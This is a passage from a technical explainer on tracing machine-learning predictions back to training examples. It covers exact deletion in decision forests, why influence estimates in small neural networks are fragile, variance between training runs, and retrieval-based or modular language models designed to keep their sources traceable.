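Brophy and colleagues were surprised that the two estimates took longer than the exact calculation, because Sharchilev and colleagues had reported that their methods were much faster than retraining. Retraining was quick because boosted trees take so little computation to train on data of this size. A developer who keeps the retrained models can also reuse them to trace other predictions.

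To test the scores, Brophy and colleagues took 100 random test cases from each dataset. For each case, they removed the highest-scoring 0.1% to 2% of the training examples, retrained the model, and measured how much the loss on that case rose. LeafRefit did best on the smaller datasets, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close behind. Ranking the examples by their exact removal effects did only slightly better than choosing them at random.

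The exact effects identified the single most influential example, but removing an example can change the structure of the trees, which changes the effects of the other examples. On average, removing the top two examples raised the loss less than removing only the first. Recalculating the effects after each removal helped, but BoostIn and LeafRefit still did better once enough examples had been removed.

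The four-example tree has a milder version of this problem. Three of its examples each have a removal effect of −2.6 for x = 4. Removing all three would leave only (4, 10), so the prediction would rise from 7.4 to 10. Adding up their separate effects would instead give a prediction of 15.2.

Methods that keep the tests fixed avoid much of this trouble. They favour examples that often share leaves with the case in question, and such examples tend to matter as a group. So the best method depends on whether someone wants to know about one training example or many. LeafRefit can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a single borrower when the removal changes a test, but still choose a better group of 100 borrowers than exact retraining does.

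Another method in the study, TREX, trains a simpler model to imitate boosted trees and writes the simpler model's prediction as a weighted sum of the training examples. Each example's share can then be read from the sum. The shares add up exactly to the simpler model's prediction, which may differ from that of the boosted trees.

### Deleting an example exactly

Brophy and Lowd found a way to get the exact result of removing an example from a random forest without retraining the whole model. They wanted to help companies comply with requests to delete personal data, but the method also gives removal effects. Their data removal-enabled (DaRE) forests classify cases into two outcomes, such as repaid and defaulted. Unlike in standard forests, every tree trains on all the data, because an example that appears several times in a tree is harder to delete.

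The training program stores some extra information in each tree:

- At each test, it stores how many examples arrived there and how many of them were positive, for example borrowers who repaid.
- For each alternative test that it considered there, it stores how many examples would have gone to the left and how many of those were positive.
- At each leaf, it stores the same two totals and a list of the examples.

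To delete a borrower, the program follows that borrower's path down from the top of the tree. At each test it subtracts the borrower from the totals and compares the alternatives again. If the current test is still the best, the program moves on to the next one, and when it reaches the leaf it updates the list and the prediction. If another test is now better, the program rebuilds the part of the tree below that point, using the leaf lists to find the examples it needs. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that nobody has to supply the training data separately, as they would for an ordinary saved tree.

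Suppose 11 borrowers reach a test, of whom six repaid and five defaulted. The program is choosing between a test for low income and a test for missed payments:

| Test | Yes | No | Gini score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 4 defaulted | 6 repaid, 1 defaulted | 0.156 |
| Missed payment | 5 defaulted, 1 repaid | 5 repaid | 0.152 |

The Gini score measures how mixed the outcomes are on each side of a test, and 0 means that each side has only one outcome. The missed-payment test has a slightly lower score than the income test, so the program uses it. If the high-income defaulter asks for deletion, the income test separates the remaining ten borrowers perfectly and its score falls to 0, while the missed-payment test scores 0.16. The program can calculate these scores from the stored totals alone, but it then has to switch to the income test and rebuild everything below it. If one of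 the four low-income defaulters asks instead, the missed-payment test still has the lower score and the program can leave it in place.

Rebuilding takes longest near the top of a tree, where almost all the examples are affected. Brophy and Lowd therefore choose the first few tests at random. The program replaces a random test only if a deletion leaves one side empty, so deleting a single example rarely changes the upper part of the tree. They also consider only a random selection of cut-off points for each feature, and found that 5 to 25 were usually enough.

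Deletion is provably exact. Training involves random choices, so "exact" here means that every possible forest is as likely after a deletion as after retraining from scratch without the example.

They then measured how many examples a DaRE forest could delete in the time it took to retrain once. The averages below cover 14 datasets. For the harder deletions, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 random examples and deleted the one that required the most rebuilding:

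| Extra error allowed for random tests | Random deletions | Harder deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No random tests | 257 | 52 |
| 0.1% | 366 | 79 |
| 0.25% | 494 | 102 |
| 0.5% | 681 | 139 |
| 1.0% | 1,272 | 263 |

Without random tests, the speed-up for random deletions ranged from 6 to 12,232 times across datasets. On the largest dataset, which contains 11 million examples from particle physics, retraining took 1.3 hours and a deletion took 0.283 seconds on average, with random tests in the top three levels of each tree.

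Brophy and Lowd suggest using these deletions to measure the effect of removing each training example. At 0.283 seconds each, ten million deletions would take about 33 days, while retraining the forest each time would take almost 1,500 years. This estimate assumes the program can restore the forest instantly after each deletion, which may be difficult for a model this large. For the physics data, a DaRE forest without random tests took up 44 gigabytes, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for an ordinary forest. When the training data is included, DaRE forests needed 6 to 26 times as much memory as ordinary forests across the 14 datasets.

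According to Brophy and Lowd, Schelter and colleagues (2021) prepare alternative branches in advance for tests that could change if a few training examples were deleted. Their method doesn't need to keep the training data, but it applies only to a more random type of forest and assumes that very few examples will be deleted.

### What traceability costs

The models that are easiest to trace are often less accurate. Brophy and colleagues compared several kinds of model before testing their attribution methods. Two of their datasets show how much the difference can vary:

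| Model | Squared error for the strength of concrete | Accuracy for whether income exceeds $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.9 | 80.3% |
| Single decision tree | 69.4 | 86.1% |
| Random forest | 54.7 | 85.2% |
| Boosted trees, four programs | 18.8–23.9 | 87.3–87.4% |

For concrete, the single tree's error was about three times that of boosted trees. For income, using a single tree would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point. The comparison may be unfair to random forests, because the researchers limited them to seven levels of tests but allowed the single trees to be deeper.

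With a single tree or a forest, a developer can get exact leaf weights and can find the effect of removing a training example much faster than with a large network, because trees are quick to train and a program can often update one branch without touching the rest. Examples outside the leaf can still affect the prediction. In boosted trees, the lists of examples in each leaf also don't show how removing an example from one tree changes the trees built after it, and Brophy and Lowd left exact deletion for these models to future work.

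Tracing a prediction to a group of examples remains difficult for all of these models, because even the fastest deletion method can't test every possible subset of the training data. Brophy and colleagues also leave open how to determine exactly how many training examples are responsible for a given prediction.

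## Why small networks are already hard to trace

The difficulties in tracing a large language model's outputs also appear in networks with only a few dozen weights, so the large model's billions of weights can't be their only cause. A straight line through six points is an even simpler place to start looking for the causes.

### A line with two shared parameters

Suppose the training examples are (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3), (7, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 9). The line that fits them best has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and all six examples help set both. For x = 8 it predicts 8.55. A decision tree with one test would split the examples between x = 3 and x = 7 and predict 8.67, the average of the last three labels.

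The line's prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels. The mean of the x values is 5, the new case is 3 above it, and the squared distances of the six x values from the mean add up to 58. The weight of an example at xᵢ is therefore:

weight = 1/6 + 3 × (xᵢ − 5)/58

Multiplying each label by its weight gives the additive shares, and fitting the line again without each example gives the removal effects:

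| Example | Weight in the line | Additive share | Removal effect | Weight in the tree | Removal effect in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 8) | 0.27 | 2.16 | 0.16 | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| (8, 9) | 0.32 | 2.90 | 0.21 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| (9, 9) | 0.37 | 3.36 | −0.38 | 1/3 | 0.17 |

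Every example affects the line's prediction, even those far from x = 8. The first has a negative weight because raising its label would lift the left end of the line and lower the right end. The effects of distant examples are small here, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that they have no upper limit. If the first label were 102 instead of 2, the prediction would fall by 4.

Every example affects all of the line's parameters, but anyone with the data can still trace its predictions exactly. Sharing parameters spreads the credit for a prediction over more examples without making it untraceable.

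Even with the line, the effect of removing two points together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and this problem gets much worse in networks. Removing (8, 9) and (9, 9) together changes the prediction by −0.29, but the changes from removing each one alone add up to only −0.17.

### What a network adds

For the line, an example's weight depends only on the x values. In a network, it also depends on how the other examples have already changed the model. This happens even with a single ReLU unit. Suppose the model's output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), w₁ starts at 1, w₂ starts at −2, and the step size is 0.25. Example A has inputs (1, 0) and label 5, and example B has inputs (1, 1) and label 3.

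If B comes first, the sum inside the unit is −1, so the unit is off and the gradient is zero. B changes nothing. If A comes first, it raises w₁ to 3, which turns the unit on for B, and B then raises both weights by 1:

| Training examples | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 4, −1 | 4 |
| B, then A | 3, −2 | 3 |
| A only | 3, −2 | 3 |
| B only | 1, −2 | 1 |

B therefore has a removal effect of 1 in the first order and 0 in the second. Without A, it would have no effect in any order. Each number is exact, but B has no single effect, because its effect depends on the order and on whether A is present.

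Something similar happens with real data. *f-INE* describes a small network trained twice on handwritten digits, with only the order of the first two images of a 1 swapped between runs. Standard methods gave one of those images a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) shows that redundant examples can hide each other's influence even in simple models that always reach the same solution, as when the boundary between two classes depends on a pair of neighbouring points. This dependence is harder to trace in networks because the other examples also determine which units are on and how strongly each responds.

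### More features than units

Looking inside the network for where it stored an example doesn't get around this. Networks often represent more features of the data, such as the colour red, than they have units, which researchers call superposition. A single unit can then respond to several features, so researchers can't label each unit with just one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in tiny networks that they could understand completely.

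*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea by using two numbers to tell three colours apart. Red is the pair (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The network reads a colour back by multiplying the stored pair by that colour's pair, number by number, and adding the results. If it has stored red, this gives 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. A ReLU then turns the negative values into 0, leaving only red.

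The trick works less well when several colours appear together. Red plus green gives the pair (0.5, 0.87), so each colour reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are usually absent. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained toy models suppress this interference but also shrink the values they read back. Superposition makes tracing harder because each number represents more than one colour. A training example that changes how the network calculates the first number for a red object can also change how it handles green and blue ones.

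*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studies how the same kind of toy network stores training examples, as opposed to features. The artificial inputs had 10,000 possible features, of which about ten were present in a typical example. The network had to compress each input into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct it.

With a small training set, the network gave each example its own direction, and the directions formed a regular polygon. A reconstruction then came largely from one stored example. With a large training set, the network gave directions to five general features, arranged in a pentagon, and mostly ignored the other 9,995. A reconstruction then relied on a feature that the network had learned from every example containing it.

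Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found that general features replaced memorised examples once each feature had appeared about ten times. This happened at around 20,000 examples in his networks, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither side could explain the difference. He also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. That example got its own direction and displaced one of the five general features. Repetition can therefore make a network memorise an individual example even when it has enough data to learn general features.

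Between the two extremes, the original networks had behaved in a way that nobody understood. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) traced this to poor training. With better learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, but above about 1,000 the networks gradually began to memorise clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. An output from such a network would come from a cluster rather than from one example or the whole training set.

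Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary experiments. Nobody in these studies removed an example and retrained the network to see how its reconstructions changed, so the link to removal effects is an inference. The studies suggest that the same network design can store examples almost separately or blend them, depending on the data.

### The dispute over influence functions

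Koh and Liang had found that influence functions worked well for a small image network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this was true more widely. They began with Iris, a set of flower measurements, and a network with one layer of five units and about 40 weights. To measure an example's true effect, they removed it and continued training from the trained weights.

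When the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured effects. Without weight decay, the correlation was only 0.508. The network was small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, so the poor result didn't come from approximating it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56.

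A model with more weights than it needs shows why weight decay can matter. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the result depends on where they started:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction without the example | Removal effect |
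| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Hessian of this model has no inverse, because some changes to the weights don't affect the loss. Adding a little damping makes the influence function usable, but it then gives zero in both rows, because the trained model fits the example perfectly and so the example's gradient is zero. If weight decay adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, both starting points lead to the same solution, with each weight at about 0.95. Basu and colleagues also found that their Hessian had no inverse without weight decay.

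They then moved on to larger image networks. For the test image with the highest loss, they took the 40 training images with the most estimated influence and compared the estimated effects with the measured ones. These are the rank correlations for some of the networks:

| Network | Digits, with weight decay | Digits, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
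| Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On the digits, the estimates got worse as the networks got deeper. The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent, and two of the networks did better without weight decay. The correlation also varied by test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network.

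On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but Basu and colleagues doubted these measurements. When they continued training for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of a single training image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the failures unclear, so they returned to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and examined how researchers validate the estimates.

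The most important reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They identified five reasons why the estimates differ from retraining:

1. Retraining from scratch starts at the initial weights, but the formula starts at the finished ones.
2. Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished weights.
3. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so any further training changes the model even if no example is missing.
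4. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
5. The computer only approximates the calculation with the Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the difference in their neural networks. Only the last two are errors in the calculation, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions were "giving accurate answers to a different question".

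That question concerns the proximal Bregman response function, which Grosse and colleagues later used as their standard for language models. Calculating it means finding weights that raise the loss on the removed example while keeping the model close to its state at the end of training. For common loss functions, keeping the predictions close amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions.

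Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates for a test loss with three other calculations. The rank correlations for handwritten digits were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Response function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
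| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation is based on only 20 images, so the smaller ones may well be due to chance, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear.

The reply defends influence functions for some uses but not for others. Bae and colleagues show that the response function can find mislabelled examples, which doesn't require knowing the exact effect of removing them. But a novelist who asks what a model would have written without her books is asking about a model that never saw them. In the two-weight example above, the model learned everything from its only training example, yet the response function gives that example an effect of zero because the finished model's weights stay the same when it is removed.

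The field has largely accepted the new question. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still used the response function instead of retraining as its reference for the influence of groups. Other researchers went back to removal effects and averaged them over many runs. In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023), Ye, Borovykh and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of many datasets that differed by one example. They used a formula for infinitely wide networks to predict the average change in the network's output for the missing example. Its predictions matched the measured changes better than influence functions or TracIn did, and took 40 minutes of computation instead of 100 hours. The test was narrow, because an example's effect on the model's answer to that same example is usually the easiest to detect, but it shows that removal effects in small networks can be predictable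 once the differences between runs average out.

### How much one example's effect varies between runs

Those differences can be large. K and Søgaard trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, or the letter A from B, using roughly 1,000 examples. They found each example's removal effect by retraining with the same starting weights, then repeated everything with one training choice changed. If removal effects were stable, the two sets of results would have a correlation close to 1:

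| What changed between runs | Correlation, digits | Correlation, letters | Overlap of the top tenth, digits | Overlap of the top tenth, letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 0.04 | 0.01 | 19% | 12% |
| Order of the data | 0.11 | 0.00 | 17% | 10% |
| Batch size | 0.15 | 0.01 | 27% | 13% |

Two random lists would overlap by about 10%, so knowing which letters mattered most in one run barely helped predict which would matter most in the next. K and Søgaard concluded that removal effects from a single run are a poor standard for judging other methods. But the tasks were easy, the networks were 95–100% accurate, and removing one example in a thousand probably made very little difference. The low correlations may mean only that the effects were small compared with chance variation.

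Averaging over more runs reduces that variation, but slowly. Suppose an output has a standard deviation of σ between runs. If a developer trains R models with an example and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/R). Reducing this error to s therefore takes:

R = 2σ²/s²

Making the measurement ten times more precise takes 100 times as many runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models, each with 300 million weights, and found that the final loss had a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.0082. With that σ, measuring an example's effect on the loss to within 0.001 would take 135 runs with the example and 135 without. Measuring it to within 0.0001 would take about 13,500 of each.

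Fixing only one source of randomness doesn't reduce the variation much. The standard deviation was still 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, and 0.0072 when only the order of the data differed.

Detecting a single example's effect takes more training runs as the training set grows. If the effect is inversely proportional to the size of the training set and the variation between runs stays the same, ten times as much data requires 100 times as many runs, and each run takes longer. This is one reason it's hard to check attribution methods on single examples in large models. The redundancy discussed earlier makes the effects smaller still.

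Developers can save some runs by giving both models in a pair the same starting weights and data order, which cancels part of the variation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test on the smallest version of GPT-2, using 1,024 short sequences of Wikipedia text. Measuring the effects of just 50 sequences took 2,550 fine-tuning runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one full model and 50 reduced ones.

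Removing a larger group of training examples produces a stronger signal, but chance differences between training runs can still outweigh it. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares two sources of variance among models trained on random subsets of the data, the choice of subset and chance differences between runs. The chance variance was 3.43 times as large as the subset variance for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, but only 0.19 and 0.39 times as large for two language tasks.

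This also affects how we should read the linear datamodeling scores from earlier. Averaging the usual five runs per subset reduces the ratio for the image classifier from 3.43 to 0.69. By Vary and colleagues' formula, even a perfect method would then reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with the measured results, so some low scores partly reflect noise in those results. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the chance variance from as few as two runs per subset. The corrected test was as accurate as the standard five-run test with two to five times fewer runs.

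### Influence as a test between two distributions

An average isn't always the right summary of a training example's effect. *f-INE* describes two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so their average effects are the same. A developer who trains once would notice only the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would care more about the second.

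*f-INE* therefore asks how easily someone could tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in the training data. They could wrongly conclude that the example was present or that it was missing. If the example has no influence, no test can do better than guessing. The more influence it has, the lower both error rates can be.

The method summarises this in one number, μ, which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. One curve represents models trained with the example, and the other represents models trained without it. If a test is allowed to wrongly report the example missing in 5% of cases, it would overlook a real removal about 74% of the time when μ = 1 and 9% of the time when μ = 3. A theorem similar to the central limit theorem justifies using bell curves when training consists of many similar small steps.

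Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example. *f-INE* instead collects its data during one run. At regular intervals, it measures how closely the gradient of a batch containing the example matches the gradient of the test case, then does the same for a batch without the example. It treats the two sets of values as samples from the two distributions. A second model, trained alongside the first, helps remove trends the values share.

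In one test, the researchers added 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. *f-INE* placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for a version of TracIn. Its scores for all the fine-tuning examples also varied 64% less across three training runs than those from the TracIn version.

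More consistent scores are useful, but they can still be wrong. Values from successive points in one run aren't independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and they may not vary the way values from separate runs do. Finding planted instructions also doesn't test whether μ matches the effect of removing an example and retraining the model.

### Which cause matters most

Random sampling of the output matters least. The experiments on small networks above involved none, and tracing was still hard.

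Shared weights are part of the reason small networks are hard to trace, because they let a change made by one example alter how the model responds to others. They can't be the whole reason, since all the examples also affect the same parameters in the fitted line, which remains exactly traceable.

Training randomness is a much bigger practical obstacle, and often the biggest for single examples. But developers can average out its effects if they can do enough training runs, or they can hold every random choice fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do in MAGIC.

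Even then, examples still interact. In the ReLU example, every number was known and nothing was random, but B's effect was still 1 or 0 depending on A. More computation can give the effect of removing B, or A and B together, from a particular training run, but it can't produce one number for B that holds whatever else is in the data. Decision trees have this problem too, because examples outside a leaf help to choose the tests. Storing examples separately therefore helps most when the ones that someone may later want to remove aren't used to decide where each example goes.

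## Generative models built to keep their sources

Decades before chatbots, researchers were building decision trees that predict the next word. In 1989, Lalit Bahl and colleagues at IBM described a tree for speech recognition that used the previous 20 words to predict the next one from a vocabulary of 5,000. The tree's tests check the earlier words, and its probability for a word is based on how often that word came next at the places in the training text that reach the same leaf.

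Suppose the text so far is "Animal Farm is a famous novel by George". The tree might test whether the last word is "George" and whether the word before it is "by". If ten training passages reach the same leaf as this text, and the next word is "Eliot" in six of them, "Orwell" in three and "Bernard" in one, the tree gives "Orwell" a probability of 0.3. Anyone with the training text can list those three passages, although passages outside the leaf also influenced the choice of tests, as in any decision tree.

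This tree gives the wrong author a higher probability because neither test checks for *Animal Farm*. Another test could check whether "Farm" appears among the last 20 words, but perhaps only one of the ten passages would pass it, or none. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10^74 different histories of 20 words, so nearly every long history is new. A tree with few tests uses little of the history, but adding many tests leaves almost no passages in each leaf. A leaf with one passage would give every word but one a probability of zero.

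The usual remedy is to mix the counts in a leaf with those from the larger groups above it. Suppose the leaf's ten passages get 60% of the weight, a group of 1,000 passages above them gets 30%, and the whole training text of a million words gets the last 10%. A passage in the leaf then has a weight of 0.0603, and every other position in the text has a weight of at least 0.0000001. The additive shares are still exact, but a full list of sources now has a million entries. Peng Xu and Frederick Jelinek (2004) found that many randomly grown trees, averaged together, predicted words better than standard tables of word-sequence counts. Averaging spreads the weight over more passages.

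Trees work better for generating tables, where each row has only a few columns. Statisticians use them to make artificial versions of confidential records. One method fills in each row from left to right. To invent a borrower, the program copies an income from a random real borrower. It then uses a tree to find real borrowers with similar incomes, picks one at random, and copies that person's savings. Every value in the artificial row has one identifiable source, though different values may come from different people. Other tree-based generators are harder to trace. Some fit a curve to the values in each leaf and draw a new value from it, so every borrower in the leaf contributes. Others use boosted trees to remove noise from a row in many small steps, which brings back the cascade effect.

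### Looking up the longest match

Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, predicts the next word by finding the longest ending of the current text that also appears in a large collection of documents, then counting which words follow it there. It does this without learning any tests. Suppose the longest matching ending is "novel by George", which appears four times in the collection. If "Eliot" follows it three times and "Orwell" once, infini-gram gives "Orwell" a probability of 0.25.

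This method is easier to trace than a decision tree because the rule for choosing passages is fixed. Removing a document can affect the prediction only if the document contains "novel by George", because only then do the counts change. If all four occurrences of the phrase are removed, the program falls back to "by George" and counts again. A developer can calculate the exact effect of removing any document or group of documents by repeating the count.

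But infini-gram also predicts the wrong author here, because the longest match leaves out the book's title. It uses "Middlemarch is a long novel by George", which shares more of its final words with the prompt than the more relevant "Animal Farm is a satire by George" does. Its developers found that it often predicts the next word of human writing correctly and can improve a neural network's predictions, but they didn't consider it ready to replace one.

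### A network with a store of examples

A nearest-neighbour language model can recognise that two passages are similar even if they use different words. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built one by adding a store of examples to a finished network with 247 million weights. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network once over a collection of text. At each position, save the 1,024 numbers that the network uses to represent the preceding words, along with the word that came next.
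2. To predict a new word, represent the current text in the same way and find the saved positions with the most similar numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 of these neighbours for each prediction.
3. Give each neighbour a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the current text, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The store's probability for a word is the total weight of the neighbours that it followed.
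4. Mix this with the network's own prediction: final probability = λ × store + (1 − λ) × network. On Wikipedia text, the best value of λ was 0.25.

Suppose the store finds only three neighbours for the sentence about *Animal Farm*:

| Saved text | Distance | Next word | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal Farm is a satire by George | 1 | Orwell | 0.665 |
| He was reading Animal Farm, by George | 2 | Orwell | 0.245 |
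| Middlemarch is a long novel by George | 3 | Eliot | 0.090 |

The store gives "Orwell" a probability of 0.910. If the network gives it 0.5, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.910 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.602. The first passage contributes 0.166 of this, the second contributes 0.061, and the network contributes the remaining 0.375. So we can trace 38% of the probability to its sources, and the other 62% comes from the shared weights.

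Deleting the first passage from the store lowers the final probability by 0.045, to 0.558, if no other passage takes its place. The drop is smaller than the passage's share because the other two neighbours gain weight. This is the exact effect of the deletion, but if the network also trained on that passage, the passage still influences the network's own prediction and the numbers that determine which neighbours are close.

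### When storing replaces training

Khandelwal and colleagues found that adding a store of the network's own training text improved its predictions, reducing perplexity on a standard Wikipedia test from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

They also tried keeping most or all of the relevant text in the store instead of training on it:

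| Network trained on | Text in the store | Tested on | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | None | Wikipedia | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | None | Wikipedia | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | None | Books | 34.84 |
| 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | Books | 20.47 |
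| Books | None | Books | 11.89 |

Storing the text worked better than training on it for Wikipedia, but much worse for books. This is probably because the first network had already learned from a sample of Wikipedia, whereas the second had never trained on the book collection and had to represent it using what it had learned from Wikipedia.

The model with books only in the store is easier to trace, because deleting a novel from the store removes almost everything the model got from it, apart from any effect on settings such as λ. But its perplexity is 20.47, compared with 11.89 for a network trained on books. The difference directly measures how much separation can worsen predictions when the shared part of a model hasn't seen similar material.

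A store also takes up a lot of space because it has almost as many entries as there are training tokens (*Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, 2021). Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each entry's numbers to 64 bytes, which comes to about 184 gigabytes for their 3 billion Wikipedia tokens and would be 64,000 gigabytes for a trillion. Compression makes the distances approximate, and using them raised perplexity from 16.06 to 16.5 in one test. The program also has to search the store again for every word (*Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, 2022).

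RETRO, which Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, searches less often because it retrieves whole passages. For each 64-token chunk of text, it looks for similar passages in a collection of up to 2 trillion tokens, and the network uses them to help predict the words that follow. RETRO has 7.5 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, but it performed about as well on a large collection of test texts.

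RETRO records exactly which passages it retrieved, but it has no equivalent of λ. The network mixes the passages into the rest of its computation, so the output doesn't split into one term per passage. A developer can still withhold a passage, run the network again and measure how the output changes. As with the nearest-neighbour model, this doesn't remove what the network learned from that passage in training.

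### One module for each source

Another approach is to give each data source its own part of the network. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, did this with a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them handle each token. Normally the experts and the router train together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains an expert without sharing any data:

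1. The developers train a model on public data and give a copy to every data owner.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one, and trains it on their own data. The public expert and the attention layers stay fixed. This teaches the new expert to work alongside the public model.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text the expert is good at.
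4. The developers put all the experts into one model and combine the lists to make the router.

To remove a source, the developers take out its expert and its list of numbers. This leaves the model they would have built if that owner had never taken part, because no other owner's training used the removed data. With FlexOlmo, developers can therefore measure the exact effect of removing a whole source without retraining. In Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensembles, by contrast, removing one source also switches off components that had trained on other sources.

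An optional last step could weaken this guarantee. After combining the experts, the developers can improve the router by training it on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. This training adjusts all the owners' lists together, so one owner's source could slightly affect another owner's list. To remove that source completely, the developers would need to repeat this step without it.

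Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with a public collection of web text and seven other sources, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Their models had up to 37 billion weights. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the model trained only on the public text. It also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computation.

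So separating a few large sources doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But removing the Reddit expert shows only what all the Reddit posts contributed together. The design doesn't separate one person's posts from another's, or the individual documents in the public data, which shaped the attention layers and the starting point for every expert. At most eight experts share 37 billion weights, so a model with an expert of similar size for each of a million authors would be far too large to build.

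### What decides where to look

These designs make stored content traceable, but the part that selects what to look up still learned from many examples at once. In the nearest-neighbour model, the network determines which passages count as similar. RETRO also uses a trained network to compare passages, and a second one to determine how to use them. FlexOlmo's router has separate weights for each source, but it applies them to values that the shared attention layers helped to produce.

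A training example can therefore affect an output without appearing in the list of sources. Suppose the network learned from a history of satire that "satire" and "famous novel" can describe the same book. The model might find the passage about *Animal Farm* because of that history, but the lookup would list only the passage.

Developers could avoid this with a fixed lookup rule, as infini-gram does, but the learned part seems to account for much of the benefit. When Khandelwal and colleagues combined their network with a model that counted exact word sequences, perplexity improved by only 0.2 points. The choice of which of the network's internal numbers to use for comparing texts also mattered. Adding a store lowered perplexity on their validation text from 17.96 to 16.06 with the best choice, but only to 17.14 with the worst.

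When Khandelwal and colleagues looked through examples by hand, they found that the store helped most with facts, names and sentences that nearly repeated the training text. People are most likely to want a source for these outputs. The finding fits OpenMined's proposal to leave common skills in shared weights and keep source-specific knowledge separate, although the store here holds every position in the text, including positions useful only for learning grammar.

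### Prototypes and one output per image

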